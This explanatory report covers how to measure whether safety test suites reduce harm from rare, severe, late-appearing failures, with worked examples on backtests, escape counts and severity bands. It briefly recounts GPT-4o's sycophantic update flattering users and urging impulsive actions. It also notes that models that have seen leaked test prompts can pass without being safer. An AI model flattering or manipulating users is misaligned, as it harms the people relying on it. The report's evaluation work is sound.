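# Measuring whether a safety test suite reduces harm when failures are rare, severe and late to appear

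## What has to be shown, and why it is hard

A safety test suite is a fixed set of automated tests that a developer runs on a system before release to find behaviour that could cause harm. The practice comes from software engineering, and developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, have adopted it. For a language model, a test usually consists of a prompt and a rule for judging the reply. A person or a second program applies the rule, and the share of acceptable replies is the suite's pass rate. The suite is meant to reduce harm, but the pass rate cannot show whether it does. When failures are rare, severe and slow to appear, counting them once the system is in use may not show this either, or not soon enough to matter.

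Safety test suites usually consist of synthetic, hand-written or real user prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial (written to provoke bad behaviour), according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Such prompts are good for finding faults, but they do not represent ordinary use, so the failure rate on them is not the rate users will meet. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are shared test sets with a scoring rule for comparing models. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and 81% test only for risks that the designers had already defined. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish more severe from less severe harms. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent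 practices for such evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

### From a failed test to harm prevented

A suite prevents harm through a series of steps: a test fails, someone acts on the failure, the fix works, and fewer people are hurt. Acting may mean retraining the model, adding a filter or holding back the release. If any step is missing, the suite can find many defects without preventing any harm.

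A test suite cannot reduce harm from a failure that none of its tests cover. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

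People had given a warning, even if the suite had not, and nobody acted on it. Automated warnings can be ignored too. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how this happened with Infer, a tool that looks for errors in program code without running it. At first Infer ran once a night over all of Facebook's Android code, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to the developers best placed to resolve them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were wrong, yet developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change while colleagues were reviewing it, and the share of reports that developers fixed rose to over 70%. The analysis and its rate of wrong reports had stayed the same, so measuring the accuracy of the reports would not have revealed this improvement.

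A fix may also fail. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, the figure was 39%. Fixes made before release may fail less often, since more testing follows them, but some may still fail.

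It can be hard to show that a safety fix has worked even when the defect is known and has been tested for directly. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on 5 November that software updates were in place, and that the district recorded five more violations by 20 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, after which there were two or three further violations. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo declared the remedy complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school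 bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The number of incidents alone cannot settle whether the fix worked, because the cars may have met more school buses in the later period.

Even if every fix works, fewer people get hurt only if the faults would otherwise have hurt someone. Marick, Bach and Kaner (2000) say in *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites* that a bad result matters little unless it damages somebody. How often a fault causes a failure matters too. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, returns to a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing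 a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Zhao offers this calculation as an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why a long list of repaired defects is weak evidence of harm prevented.

### What to count

An *outcome metric* measures what happens in real use, such as failures or injuries per unit of use. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, which evaluators may count in conversations, miles or hours. A count of failures means little without the exposure, as the Waymo case shows. The unit also has to fit the service. Zhao notes that a single prompt and reply may be the right unit for a narrow task such as classification, while settling a billing dispute can take several turns.

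An *escape* is a defect present at release that the tests missed and that showed up in use. GPT-4o's sycophancy was an escape. A defect that never shows up in use doesn't count, so a little-used product will have few escapes however bad its tests were.

The *detection rate* is the share of known failures that the suite flags. It is hard to measure how many failures the suite misses overall, because some are unknown. Facebook's engineers make no claim about how many bugs their tools miss, since they reason that nobody can count unknown bugs. Instead, they track the reports that developers act on and the missed bugs that later come to light.

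Everything else is a *stand-in measure*, something easier to observe than harm that is used in its place. The most common is a pass rate, which should not be read as a measure of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm in use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the test is multiple-choice or open-ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

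Outcome metrics avoid these problems, but they require someone to monitor the system in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) concluded from a literature review and three workshops that validated methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

### The system and the suite

People who ask whether a suite "works" may be asking how safe the system is or how much the suite contributed to that safety. An outcome metric can answer the first question, given enough exposure. Answering the second also requires knowing how much harm the system would have caused if the developer had not used the suite, which nobody observes directly.

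Whether a model is safe and whether its test suite reduces harm are separate questions. A model that behaves cautiously may be safe even if its suite is useless. If a model starts with many serious faults, it may still be dangerous after an excellent suite has led developers to fix most of them. A perfect pass rate is therefore ambiguous, since the model may be safe or the tests may be weak. If every test passes the first time, the suite has prompted no repairs in that release, so any safety the release has came from something else, possibly earlier work that used the same tests.

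Software engineers similarly distinguish two purposes of testing, which Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call debug testing and operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. Debug testing looks for defects so that developers can remove them. Operational testing runs the program on inputs distributed as in real use to estimate how reliable it is. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice and operational testing to the driving examination. Debug testing changes how safe the system is but does not measure the change, while operational testing provides evidence about how safe the system is.

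Frankl and colleagues proposed comparing testing methods by the probability that the program will fail in operation after developers have eliminated every failure found in testing. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the probability that a set of tests finds at least one failure. The two measures can rank methods differently, because a method that readily finds trivial faults may leave a less reliable program than one that finds fewer but larger faults. Their model is deliberately simple in two ways that matter for a safety suite. It assumes that repairs introduce no new failures, and it treats all failures as equally serious unless one applies it to each class of severity separately.

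Marick and colleagues give an example in which the testing that removes more defects gives worse information about the product. The product has five subsystems. In one scenario, the testers spend nearly all their effort on a single subsystem, where they find 100 bugs, and customers later report 48 bugs in the other four. In the other scenario, the testers spread their effort, find 74 bugs, and leave 74 for customers. Marick and colleagues judge that the first team did the worse job, because it could tell the manager nothing about four-fifths of the product before release. Kaner, one of the three, was less sure. He thought concentrating on the worst subsystem was right if the company just wanted to remove as many defects as possible in a fixed time. The disagreement largely disappears once we ask separately how well the testing informed the manager and how many defects it removed.

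### An invented example

This report uses the same example throughout, with invented numbers. A developer releases a new version of a language model every eight weeks, and each release handles 50 million conversations. The developer is concerned about severe failure S, which occurs once in 20 million conversations, and catastrophic failure C, which occurs once in 10 billion. Someone builds a new test suite and claims that it will halve both rates.

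| Failure | Current rate | Expected now | Expected if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 in 20 million conversations | 2.5 per release | 1.25 per release |
| C | 1 in 10 billion conversations | 1 in 200 releases (about 31 years) | 1 in 400 releases (about 61 years) |

To halve S, the suite would have to flag the faults behind more than half of all S failures if some flagged faults go unfixed or some fixes fail. Suppose the developer acts on 70% of what the suite flags, about the share Facebook's engineers reached with Infer, and 80% of the fixes work, roughly what Yin and colleagues' figures suggest. Then only 56% of the flagged risk goes away (0.7 × 0.8). The suite would have to flag the faults behind 89% of all S failures to halve S (0.5 / 0.56), and flagging 60% would cut S by about a third. Both percentages come from ordinary software and may not carry over to language models,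 but some loss at each step is likely in any system.

### Rarity, severity and delay

S failures are so rare that the evaluator has too few to tell whether the rate has fallen. If a release produces two, that is almost as likely at the halved rate as at the old one (22% against 26%, if failures occur independently). Testing before release runs into the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the value of a clean result depends on how common the harm is. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. S failures are far rarer than that, and the chance of seeing even one in 520 ordinary conversations is about 1 in 38,000. The developer should therefore expect a clean run whether or not the suite has any effect. Harder prompts make a failure more likely to appear, but by a factor that is usually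 unknown.

C is too severe for a developer to learn about it by waiting for it to happen. OpenAI could release the sycophantic update, watch what happened over a weekend and withdraw it, but every observation of C would be a catastrophe. Waiting would also not produce a usable series, because the developer would presumably withdraw or rebuild the model after one such event, and later data would concern a different system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* draws a parallel with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of observed injuries in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, was among the failures that led to today's requirement for trials large enough to detect an effect, with a plan fixed in advance. The parallel holds better for S than for C, because a trial large enough to observe C would need tens of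 billions of conversations and would have to let C happen.

When failures appear late, results arrive after the decision they should inform. Some harms develop slowly, as when a person follows bad medical advice and falls ill months later. Others happen at once, but the developer doesn't learn of them for months. If a severe failure takes six months to come to light, a developer that releases every two months will have put out three more releases by then. Early failure counts are also too low, especially for the newest release, which is the one tested with the new suite. A suite that does nothing can therefore look effective for a while.

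These difficulties determine the order of the work. The evaluator first chooses what to compare the releases that went through the suite with. The next steps are to count the escapes, work out how much exposure is needed before a halving in their number would show, correct for failures that surface late or go unreported, and trace each incident back to the tests that should have caught it. This may give an answer for S after enough releases, but it will not give one for C in any useful time. For C, the evaluator has to use less direct evidence: minor failures and near misses (events that could have led to serious harm but did not), defects planted to see whether the suite flags them, statistical estimates of rates too low to observe, and forecasts that the developer makes before release and checks afterwards.

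## Choosing a comparison that isolates the effect of the suite

The effect of a test suite is the difference between the harm users suffer with it and the harm the same users would have suffered over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, called the *counterfactual*, so every way of measuring the effect needs an observable substitute for it.

The comparison should hold constant everything except what the suite itself changes. If engineers stop probing the model by hand because an automated suite exists, any resulting harm is part of the suite's effect and should count against it. Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023), in *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, treat this kind of overconfidence as one way automated testing can lead to more bugs, although they could not measure it.

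### What else changes between releases

Comparing the last release before the suite with the first one after it does not isolate the suite's effect, because other things change between releases. A new model is usually more capable, so people trust it with harder tasks. The number and kind of users change, and so does the effort that goes into finding failures. The developer may also add a filter that blocks dangerous replies in production, and evaluators may mistake the filter's effect for the suite's.

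Growth in use alone can hide a real improvement. In the running example, the developer expects 2.5 severe failures (S) per release from 50 million conversations. Suppose the suite halves the rate, to one in 40 million, while use grows to 120 million conversations. The expected count then rises from 2.5 to 3, so the suite seems to have made things worse. Dividing the count by exposure, here the number of conversations, corrects for the growth in use.

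Comparing failure rates before and after the suite is introduced can hide its benefit if the kind of use also changes. Suppose a developer expects 2.5 failures in 50 million conversations, with 1.5 coming from the 5 million about medical problems and 1 from the other 45 million. The suite halves the risk in both groups, but medical conversations triple to 15 million while the total stays at 50 million. The developer should now expect 2.25 failures from medical conversations and 0.39 from the rest, or 2.64 in all, so the overall rate rises slightly despite the suite's benefit. Comparing each group with its own earlier rate would reveal the improvement, but only if the developer had recorded the groups separately.

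Better reporting can also hide an improvement. If the developer used to learn of 40% of S failures and now learns of 80%, its recorded average will stay at one per release when the true average halves from 2.5 to 1.25 (2.5 × 0.4 = 1 and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

A useless suite can also look effective, especially if the developer introduces it after a bad release. If releases average 2.5 failures each, about one in nine will have five or more by chance. The next release will have 2.5 on average whether or not anyone adds tests, so a suite introduced after five failures will seem to have halved them.

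### Introducing the suite at random or in stages

The strongest design assigns the suite to products or teams at random. With enough of them, differences in capability, users, safeguards and reporting should roughly balance out. A developer that wants every product to have the suite eventually can instead randomise the order in which they get it (*staggered introduction*). With eight products, it might draw two by lot to receive the suite at each of four release dates. Between the first and last dates, some products have the suite and others don't, so a news story that prompts users everywhere to report more failures affects both groups. Each product can also be compared with itself before and after it gets the suite.

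Randomising use of the suite requires several products whose testing can differ, with the same definition of a failure and the same reporting effort for all of them. The developer in the example has only one model, so it could randomise only by release, deciding at random before each one whether to use the suite. A fault that engineers fix in a release with the suite would then stay fixed in the next release without it, which would make the suite look less effective than it is. Products built on the same underlying model have this problem too. Randomisation also doesn't solve the shortage of events when failures are as rare as S.

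The evaluator also has to check that teams given the suite use it. Soares and colleagues studied projects that had adopted continuous integration, in which software automatically builds and tests each change programmers submit. They kept only projects with real build and test activity, because some adopt the service in name only. In a randomised comparison, however, the evaluator should keep teams that ignore the suite in their assigned group. Those teams probably differ from the rest in other ways, so dropping them would undo the randomisation. The comparison then measures the effect of introducing the suite, including on teams that ignore it.

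### Before and after, with an unaffected comparison group

When a developer will not randomise, the next best design is to compare failure rates over several releases before and after the suite is introduced, both in the product that gets it and in a similar product that doesn't. Suppose each product has 25 S failures over ten releases and 500 million conversations. Over the next ten releases, with the same amount of use, the product with the suite has 10 and the other has 20. Failures fell by 60% in the product with the suite, but they also fell by 20% in the other. If the first product would also have fallen to 20 without the suite, the suite has halved its failure rate.

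This comparison depends on the assumption that the two products would have followed parallel trends without the suite. Nobody can prove this, but it is more plausible if they moved together for a long time before the suite was introduced. The comparison fails if another change, such as a new filter, affects only one of the products at the same time. It also fails if the suite affects the comparison product too, perhaps because its engineers have borrowed the tests.

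Trends over time have complicated research on continuous integration. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) compared how long accepted code changes took to reach users before and after projects adopted Travis CI, a continuous integration service. Delivery became faster in only 51.3% of projects. The service may have made little difference, or projects may have adopted it just as their workload was growing. The researchers then examined whether an increase in submitted changes explained the result.

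Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, objected that an earlier study of the same question had not controlled for the normal changes in delivery time over a project's life. They repeated the study with the same projects and method, then used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump at the date of adoption beyond the existing trend. They also added a control group of comparable projects that had never used continuous integration. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *Studying the impact of adopting continuous integration on the delivery time*, they concluded that trends were less of a problem than they had feared, but that the control group led to "at least subtly, different results". Delivery time seemed to depend more on when in the release cycle a change arrived than on continuous integration. Although delivery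 time is not a measure of harm, the same design would work for failure counts.

### Testing the suite on past incidents

A *backtest* runs the suite on past releases whose later failures are known, to see which of them the suite would have flagged. It needs only one product, exposes no users to risk and can produce a result within days. The developer must have kept the old models, the instructions and filters used with them, and a record of what went wrong.

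One software team described an informal backtest on InfoQ, a trade site. The team collected 189 defects that customers had reported over two and a half years and judged what kind of test or technique could have caught each one earlier. This is a good way to decide which tests to write, but it overestimates detection because it is easy to think of a test for a defect one already knows about. A proper backtest requires running an actual suite on the old release.

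Even then, the people who wrote the tests may have known about the incidents. Suppose the new suite in the example flags 9 of 12 past S incidents (75%), including all seven that the test writers knew about when they wrote it. A test based on an incident should flag that incident, and doing so shows only that the writer copied it correctly. The suite flags two of the other five incidents (40%), and only those two catches are evidence that it can find something its writers had not already seen.

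With just five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval), but the correction still matters. If 56% of the flagged risk goes away after repairs, as in the earlier calculation, a 75% detection rate would cut S by 42% and a 40% rate would cut it by 22%. Both are less than the halving claimed for the suite. Backtests probably overstate the detection rates of many safety suites in this way, since most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only risks their designers had already defined.

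The remedy is to freeze the suite and then score it only on incidents that come to light later. The freeze has to cover the prompts, the grading rules, any model that judges the replies, and the threshold for flagging a result. Every later incident counts, including kinds the suite doesn't test for. If someone writes a new test in response to an incident, that test belongs to a new version of the suite with its own date. The developer should also keep the prompts private. Yu and colleagues warn that models trained on more and more of the internet may already have seen test examples meant to be held out. Such a model could pass without being any safer.

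At 2.5 S failures per release, the developer would have to wait about five releases, or 40 weeks, to collect another 12, even if each one were discovered immediately.

Once developers start acting on the suite's results, the incidents it would have caught no longer happen, so the later incidents are mostly ones it missed. If a suite flagged nine of every 12 potential incidents and every fix worked, it would score zero out of three on the incidents that still happened. The evaluator therefore has to score it on releases where nobody acted on its results. These could come from products that a staggered introduction has not yet reached, or from a period in which the suite runs but its results stay sealed.

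The evaluator should also run the suite on releases that caused no known trouble and record how often it flags them, because a suite that flagged everything would score 12 out of 12 on the incidents alone. A flag should count as a catch only if it points to the behaviour that caused the incident. For example, a flag for rude language doesn't mean the suite would have prevented a dangerous medical answer.

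### Removing part of the suite

In the last design, the evaluator checks what the developer would miss without some of the tests. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (2019) lists a version of this design among the ways to study test coverage. In that version, researchers vary how much of the code the tests cover and see how many known faults the tests still expose. An evaluator can often make this comparison using saved results, without weakening the testing of any real release.

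Suppose one group of tests flagged 20 faults over several releases, and other tests in the suite also flagged 14 of them. Without the group, the suite would have missed the other six, so the group's contribution, given the rest of the suite, is six faults rather than 20. This figure helps a developer decide which tests are worth their running time.

Overlap between groups of tests can also mislead the evaluator. If two groups flag the same ten faults, each looks worthless because removing it alone loses nothing, but removing both loses all ten. The evaluator therefore has to remove groups in combination as well as one at a time. This design is weaker than a backtest because it normally starts from faults that the suite found before release. Nobody knows how many of those faults would have hurt anyone, and the design can't detect faults that the whole suite misses. Planting failures in a system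 can help show what kinds of failure the suite misses.

### Withholding tests, and releases that never happen

Any comparison between live products leaves some users without the suite for a while. If the claim about the suite is true, a product of the size in the example that waits for two releases will have an extra 2.5 S failures on average (2 × 1.25). The argument for accepting this is that nobody yet knows whether the suite works. If it doesn't, users lose nothing by waiting, and the developer avoids relying for years on tests that prevent nothing. The argument weakens as evidence for the suite accumulates, and is strongest when the developer lacks the staff to introduce the suite everywhere at once, since some products have to wait anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. Every product should keep its existing tests while it waits.

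Once the suite has shown that a release can cause severe harm, the developer cannot reasonably ship it for the sake of an experiment. The evaluation should therefore randomize whether the suite runs, but never whether anyone acts on a warning. If the results of a silent run are sealed, someone outside the evaluation needs to read them and have the power to stop the release. Each time that person stops a release, the evaluation loses a case, possibly its most informative one.

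For the catastrophic failure C, withholding the suite is much harder to defend. If the suite halves the rate, going without it for two releases adds about a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe. C is also too rare for the trial to show whether the suite reduces it.

If a suite flags a fault and the developer blocks the release, nobody learns how many failures the blocked model would have caused. The model might have injured several people, or the alarm might have been false. Counting failures only in released models leaves out these cases, which may include the ones where the suite prevented the most harm.

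In a randomised or staggered comparison, the evaluator can count failures and conversations for each product over fixed calendar periods, regardless of which version is running. If the suite blocks a new version and the old one stays in service, the old version's failures count towards the group with the suite. This measures the average effect of having the suite, including the delays it causes, but not how a particular blocked model would have behaved. The developer could estimate that model's failure rate by having it reply to real past conversations.

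### Field studies of testing practices

None of the studies described here randomly assigned products to use a safety test suite and then counted the harm. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared teams or projects that adopted a testing practice with others that did not, usually measuring defects rather than harm.

The benefit of continuous integration may depend on the setting. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a systematic review, found that researchers credit the practice with fewer reported defects and faster repairs. *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (2017) examined how developers submitted changes, collaborated and resolved bugs in 150 open-source and 123 proprietary projects. The practice appeared beneficial only in the open-source projects.

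Soares and colleagues tried to separate the effect of continuous integration from the differences between projects that adopt it and projects that don't. They narrowed 27,885 projects to 74 that used it and 74 that did not. They followed the adopters for the 12 months after adoption and the others for 12 months at a similar age. The raw difference in bug reports was negligible, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.13). But the adopters were more popular and more active. Popular software has more users to run into bugs and report them, so the adopters could have had as many reports even if their software failed less often.

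To decide what to hold constant, the researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects from earlier studies and checked it against their data. They found that project age was an important confounder, since it affects both whether a project uses continuous integration and how many bugs people report. They concluded that continuous integration influences bug reports, both directly and by changing how developers work. Their tests show which variables depend on one another, but not how many defects continuous integration prevents.

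Their case also shows how adjustment can go wrong. Under the original diagram, an evaluator would hold constant age and commit frequency (how often developers submit changes). In the revised diagram, continuous integration affects commit frequency. If continuous integration reduces bugs partly by making changes smaller and more frequent, then comparing only projects with the same commit frequency removes part of the benefit the evaluator wants to measure.

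Studies of test-driven development, in which programmers write a failing test before the code that makes it pass, report much larger effects. Maximilien and Williams's *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM* describes a team that wrote new software for devices such as receipt printers and barcode scanners, with about 71,000 lines of code and 2,400 automated tests. Later testing before release found 3.7 defects per 1,000 lines, compared with 7.0 for a comparable older product whose developers had tested less systematically.

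The older product's team was experienced, while seven of the nine full-time engineers on the new product were unfamiliar with its specification and devices, which makes the result more impressive. But the new team also designed its software in more detail before coding and combined everyone's work daily instead of near the end, either of which could have reduced defects. The testers also knew about the new practice and had halved their forecast in advance, from 8 defects per 1,000 lines to 4, so they may not have looked as hard for defects.

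A larger study by Nagappan and colleagues covered three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. Chang explains in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* that the Microsoft teams and their comparison teams worked under the same senior manager, which removes some differences between them. According to figures reproduced by Kelly, the IBM team had 39% fewer defects per line of code than its comparison team, and the Microsoft teams working on Windows, MSN and Visual Studio had 62%, 76% and 91% fewer than theirs. Managers estimated that development took 15% to 35% longer.

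Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, discusses a study of test-driven development that included teams at Microsoft. He considers it one of the stronger studies of the practice, partly because the researchers made the comparison afterwards and so did not influence the data collection. He also points out that the Microsoft teams had chosen the practice themselves, without anyone enforcing it. A team that volunteers for extra testing may be more careful in other ways, and a team required to do it may benefit less. Chang describes a similar pattern with assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their code. Code with more assertions had fewer defects, but the engineers who used them well also tended to be experienced and well trained. Santos et al. observe that the measured benefit of test-driven development seems to depend largely on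 how each study was done, including its participants and programming environment.

Other studies have found weaker evidence of a link between the amount of testing and later defects. Gren and Antinyan (2019), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, received 235 survey responses from practitioners at seven organisations. At one of the organisations, they also compared the share of code with unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, with the number of defects found after that testing. They found weak correlations or none in both the survey and the comparison. Chang reports that the share of code covered by tests was not the best guide to failures after release at Microsoft either. The tests may cover 99% of a program and miss the 1% that customers use most. Developers may also test the most error-prone code most heavily, in which case good tests would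 go together with many defects even if they prevented others.

The large reductions at Microsoft and IBM were in defects found before release. Nagappan told Chang that better code would significantly reduce maintenance costs after release, which is plausible, but the published comparison did not cover that period. Later testing might have caught most of the extra defects in the other teams' code, in which case users would have noticed little difference.

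## Counting the defects that escape to users

A fall in the defects found before release, like those at Microsoft and IBM, helps users only if fewer defects then reach them. An evaluator can check this by counting the defects that reach users, called escapes, and comparing the count with either the amount of use (exposure) or the number of defects that testing caught. Let F be the number of defects found by testing, E the number of escapes during the *follow-up window* (a fixed period after release) and N the exposure. Suppose testing finds 90 defects in a release and 10 more escape over 50 million conversations.

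| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Escape count | E | 10 |
| Escapes per unit of exposure | E / N | 0.2 per million conversations |
| Defect detection percentage | F / (F + E) | 90% |
| Escape rate | E / (F + E) | 10% |

The defect detection percentage and the escape rate add up to 100%. Despite its name, the escape rate is a share of known defects, not a rate of failure in use.

The percentage of defects that testing finds is more informative than the number it finds, because the number leaves out the defects it missed. Goldsmith, writing on EuroSTAR Huddle, a site for software testers, points out that finding 25 of 250 defects is much less effective than finding all of 30. But nobody knows the total until nearly all the hidden defects have been found, and updates keep adding new ones. Goldsmith therefore thinks the percentage is better for judging a testing process across many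 projects than for judging a single project.

### Rules for counting

Two teams can get different percentages from the same records if, for example, they define a defect differently. *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12% of the entries in the bug tracker for SAP HANA, a large commercial database, were features, enhancements or performance issues. An evaluator who counted every entry would get a higher total than one who counted only bugs.

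O'Reilly's *Avoiding the Dreaded "Test Escape"*, an extract from a handbook for test managers, counts only defects that the testers could reasonably have found, which excludes those that appear only with unusual hardware or obscure operations. This is the wrong rule for a safety test suite, though it may be fair to the testers. Severe failures may well need an unusual combination of circumstances, and they hurt people just as much when testers could not reasonably have found the defect. The evaluator should count every defect that escapes and note separately which ones no practical test would have caught.

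Whoever confirms the defects should have no stake in the result and, if possible, should not know which releases went through the new suite. In *Measurement Issues and Software Testing*, Kaner (2001) argues that a measure has to meet a higher standard once rewards or punishments depend on it. A test manager whose bonus depends on the escape rate has a reason to classify a doubtful defect report as a feature request.

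Fifty reports of the same fault count as one escape only if someone recognises them as duplicates. If the team gets better at merging reports in the same month that it adopts the suite, the escape count will fall even if the suite does nothing. The team should therefore merge reports the same way before and after adopting the suite. It should also record how many failures each defect caused, because one escape may harm one person or thousands.

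Gergely, Beszédes and colleagues say in *Effect of Test Completeness and Redundancy Measurement on Post Release Failures* that companies often release systems with known defects because time and money have run out. O'Reilly does not count these defects as escapes, which is right for judging whether the tests can find defects, but users still suffer the consequences. If a suite finds 100 defects, the developer ships them all unfixed and no others turn up, the defect detection percentage is 100% but the suite has prevented no harm. The outcome metric should therefore include failures caused by known defects.

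Even written rules for counting escapes can contain errors. The software-testing site DevelopSense has an error-spotting exercise that reproduces a company's old instructions for calculating its escape rate. The instructions define an escape as a defect that someone finds while using a released product. But the database search they prescribe covers defects recorded from the first shipment of the previous version until a year after the first shipment of the current one. The search therefore seems to include defects that the company's own testers found in the current version before its release.

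Every release also needs a follow-up window of the same length, or older releases will have had more time to accumulate escaped defects. O'Reilly suggests that in many settings most defects in the field are found within three months to a year. Newer versions will be in use by then, so each report has to record which version failed.

### How the percentage misleads

The defect detection percentage can improve without any benefit to users, as two changes to the invented release show.

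| Situation | Found by testing | Escaped | Reported by users | Calculated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Testing finds 100 more trivial defects | 190 | 10 | 10 | 95% |
| Users report only half the escapes | 90 | 10 | 5 | 94.7% |

Finding another 100 trivial defects raises the percentage to 95%, but the same ten defects still reach users. The percentage rises almost as much if testing stays the same and users report only five of those ten defects. Either change roughly halves the calculated escape rate, so a developer could mistake it for the halving of harm that the suite's makers promise in the running example.

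The percentage of defects that testing catches can also hide a real improvement. If testing finds 90 defects and ten escape to users, it has caught 90%. If programmers then write better code, so that testing finds 45 and five escape, the percentage stays the same although half as many defects reach users. If they instead eliminate only defects that testing would have caught, so that it finds 40 and ten still escape, the percentage falls to 80% and the tests look worse, although users are no worse off.

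Measuring escapes per unit of exposure avoids these problems because the calculation does not use the number of defects found before release. Under-reporting still distorts the rate, so the evaluator has to estimate how many failures go unreported.

Kaner gives an example of how little a manager can learn from the number of defects a tester finds. He assigned one tester to look only for problems serious enough to stop a release. That tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while his eleven colleagues reported perhaps 25 to 150 each. But in most weeks he found at least one of the defects that led the team to hold the product back for six months.

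### Splitting the results by severity

Results have to be split by severity because trivial defects usually dominate the total. The original release might break down like this:

| Severity | Found by testing | Escaped | Defect detection percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Moderate | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Severe | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The overall figure of 90% mostly reflects minor defects. Testing caught two of the three severe defects, or 67%, but three are too few to support a conclusion. A fourth severe defect that escaped testing would have lowered the severe-defect figure to 50%, and without the one that did escape, it would have been 100%.

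It is better to report each severity band separately, with boundaries set before seeing the results, than to avoid small numbers by combining the bands into a weighted total. Severity levels are only an order, as Kaner explains, and nobody knows whether the step from moderate to serious is as large as the step from serious to fatal. The choice of weights can therefore change which release looks worse. Suppose one release has one severe and two moderate escapes, while another has eight moderate ones. The first is worse if a severe escape counts as ten moderate ones (12 against 8), but the second is worse if it counts as five (7 against 8).

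Hackbarth, Mockus and Sethi focus on serious defects that customers report, and define a system as one installation at a customer's site. Installations are a natural unit of exposure for this kind of software. Leaving out minor defects makes the measure more relevant but leaves fewer events to count.

The severe band usually contains very few escaped defects, because most defects are not severe and developers try hardest to remove the ones that are. Even the total across all bands can be very small. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a project with 110 defects found in testing and two reported after release, a defect detection percentage of 98.2%. The paper warns that two defects are too few for a robust estimate. If escapes occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for their expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the percentage could be as low as about 94% or as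 high as nearly 100%.

In the running example, about one release in 12 would have no severe failures (S) by chance, even at the old rate. The band for the catastrophic failure (C) would be empty in almost every release. If testing finds no defects that could cause C and none show up in use, the defect detection percentage for that band is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Code coverage and defects after release

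Software researchers have often used *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests, to study whether more thorough testing leaves fewer defects. Line coverage counts lines of code, and branch coverage counts the alternative routes a program can take at each decision. A test must run faulty code to reveal the fault, but it can run the code and still miss the fault.

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, measured test coverage in 100 open-source Java projects and counted the bugs people reported after release. Projects with higher coverage did not have noticeably fewer bugs. The rank correlation between coverage and bugs, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.06, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). Projects with higher coverage did not have noticeably fewer bugs for their size either.

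The correlation was stronger, at −0.36, when Kochhar and colleagues divided coverage by complexity, which is roughly the number of independent routes through the code. Project size probably explains this result, though *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) still cites it. Larger projects are more complex and have more bugs, so dividing by complexity gives them a low score however good their tests are. The negative correlation disappeared when the researchers also divided the number of bugs by lines of code.

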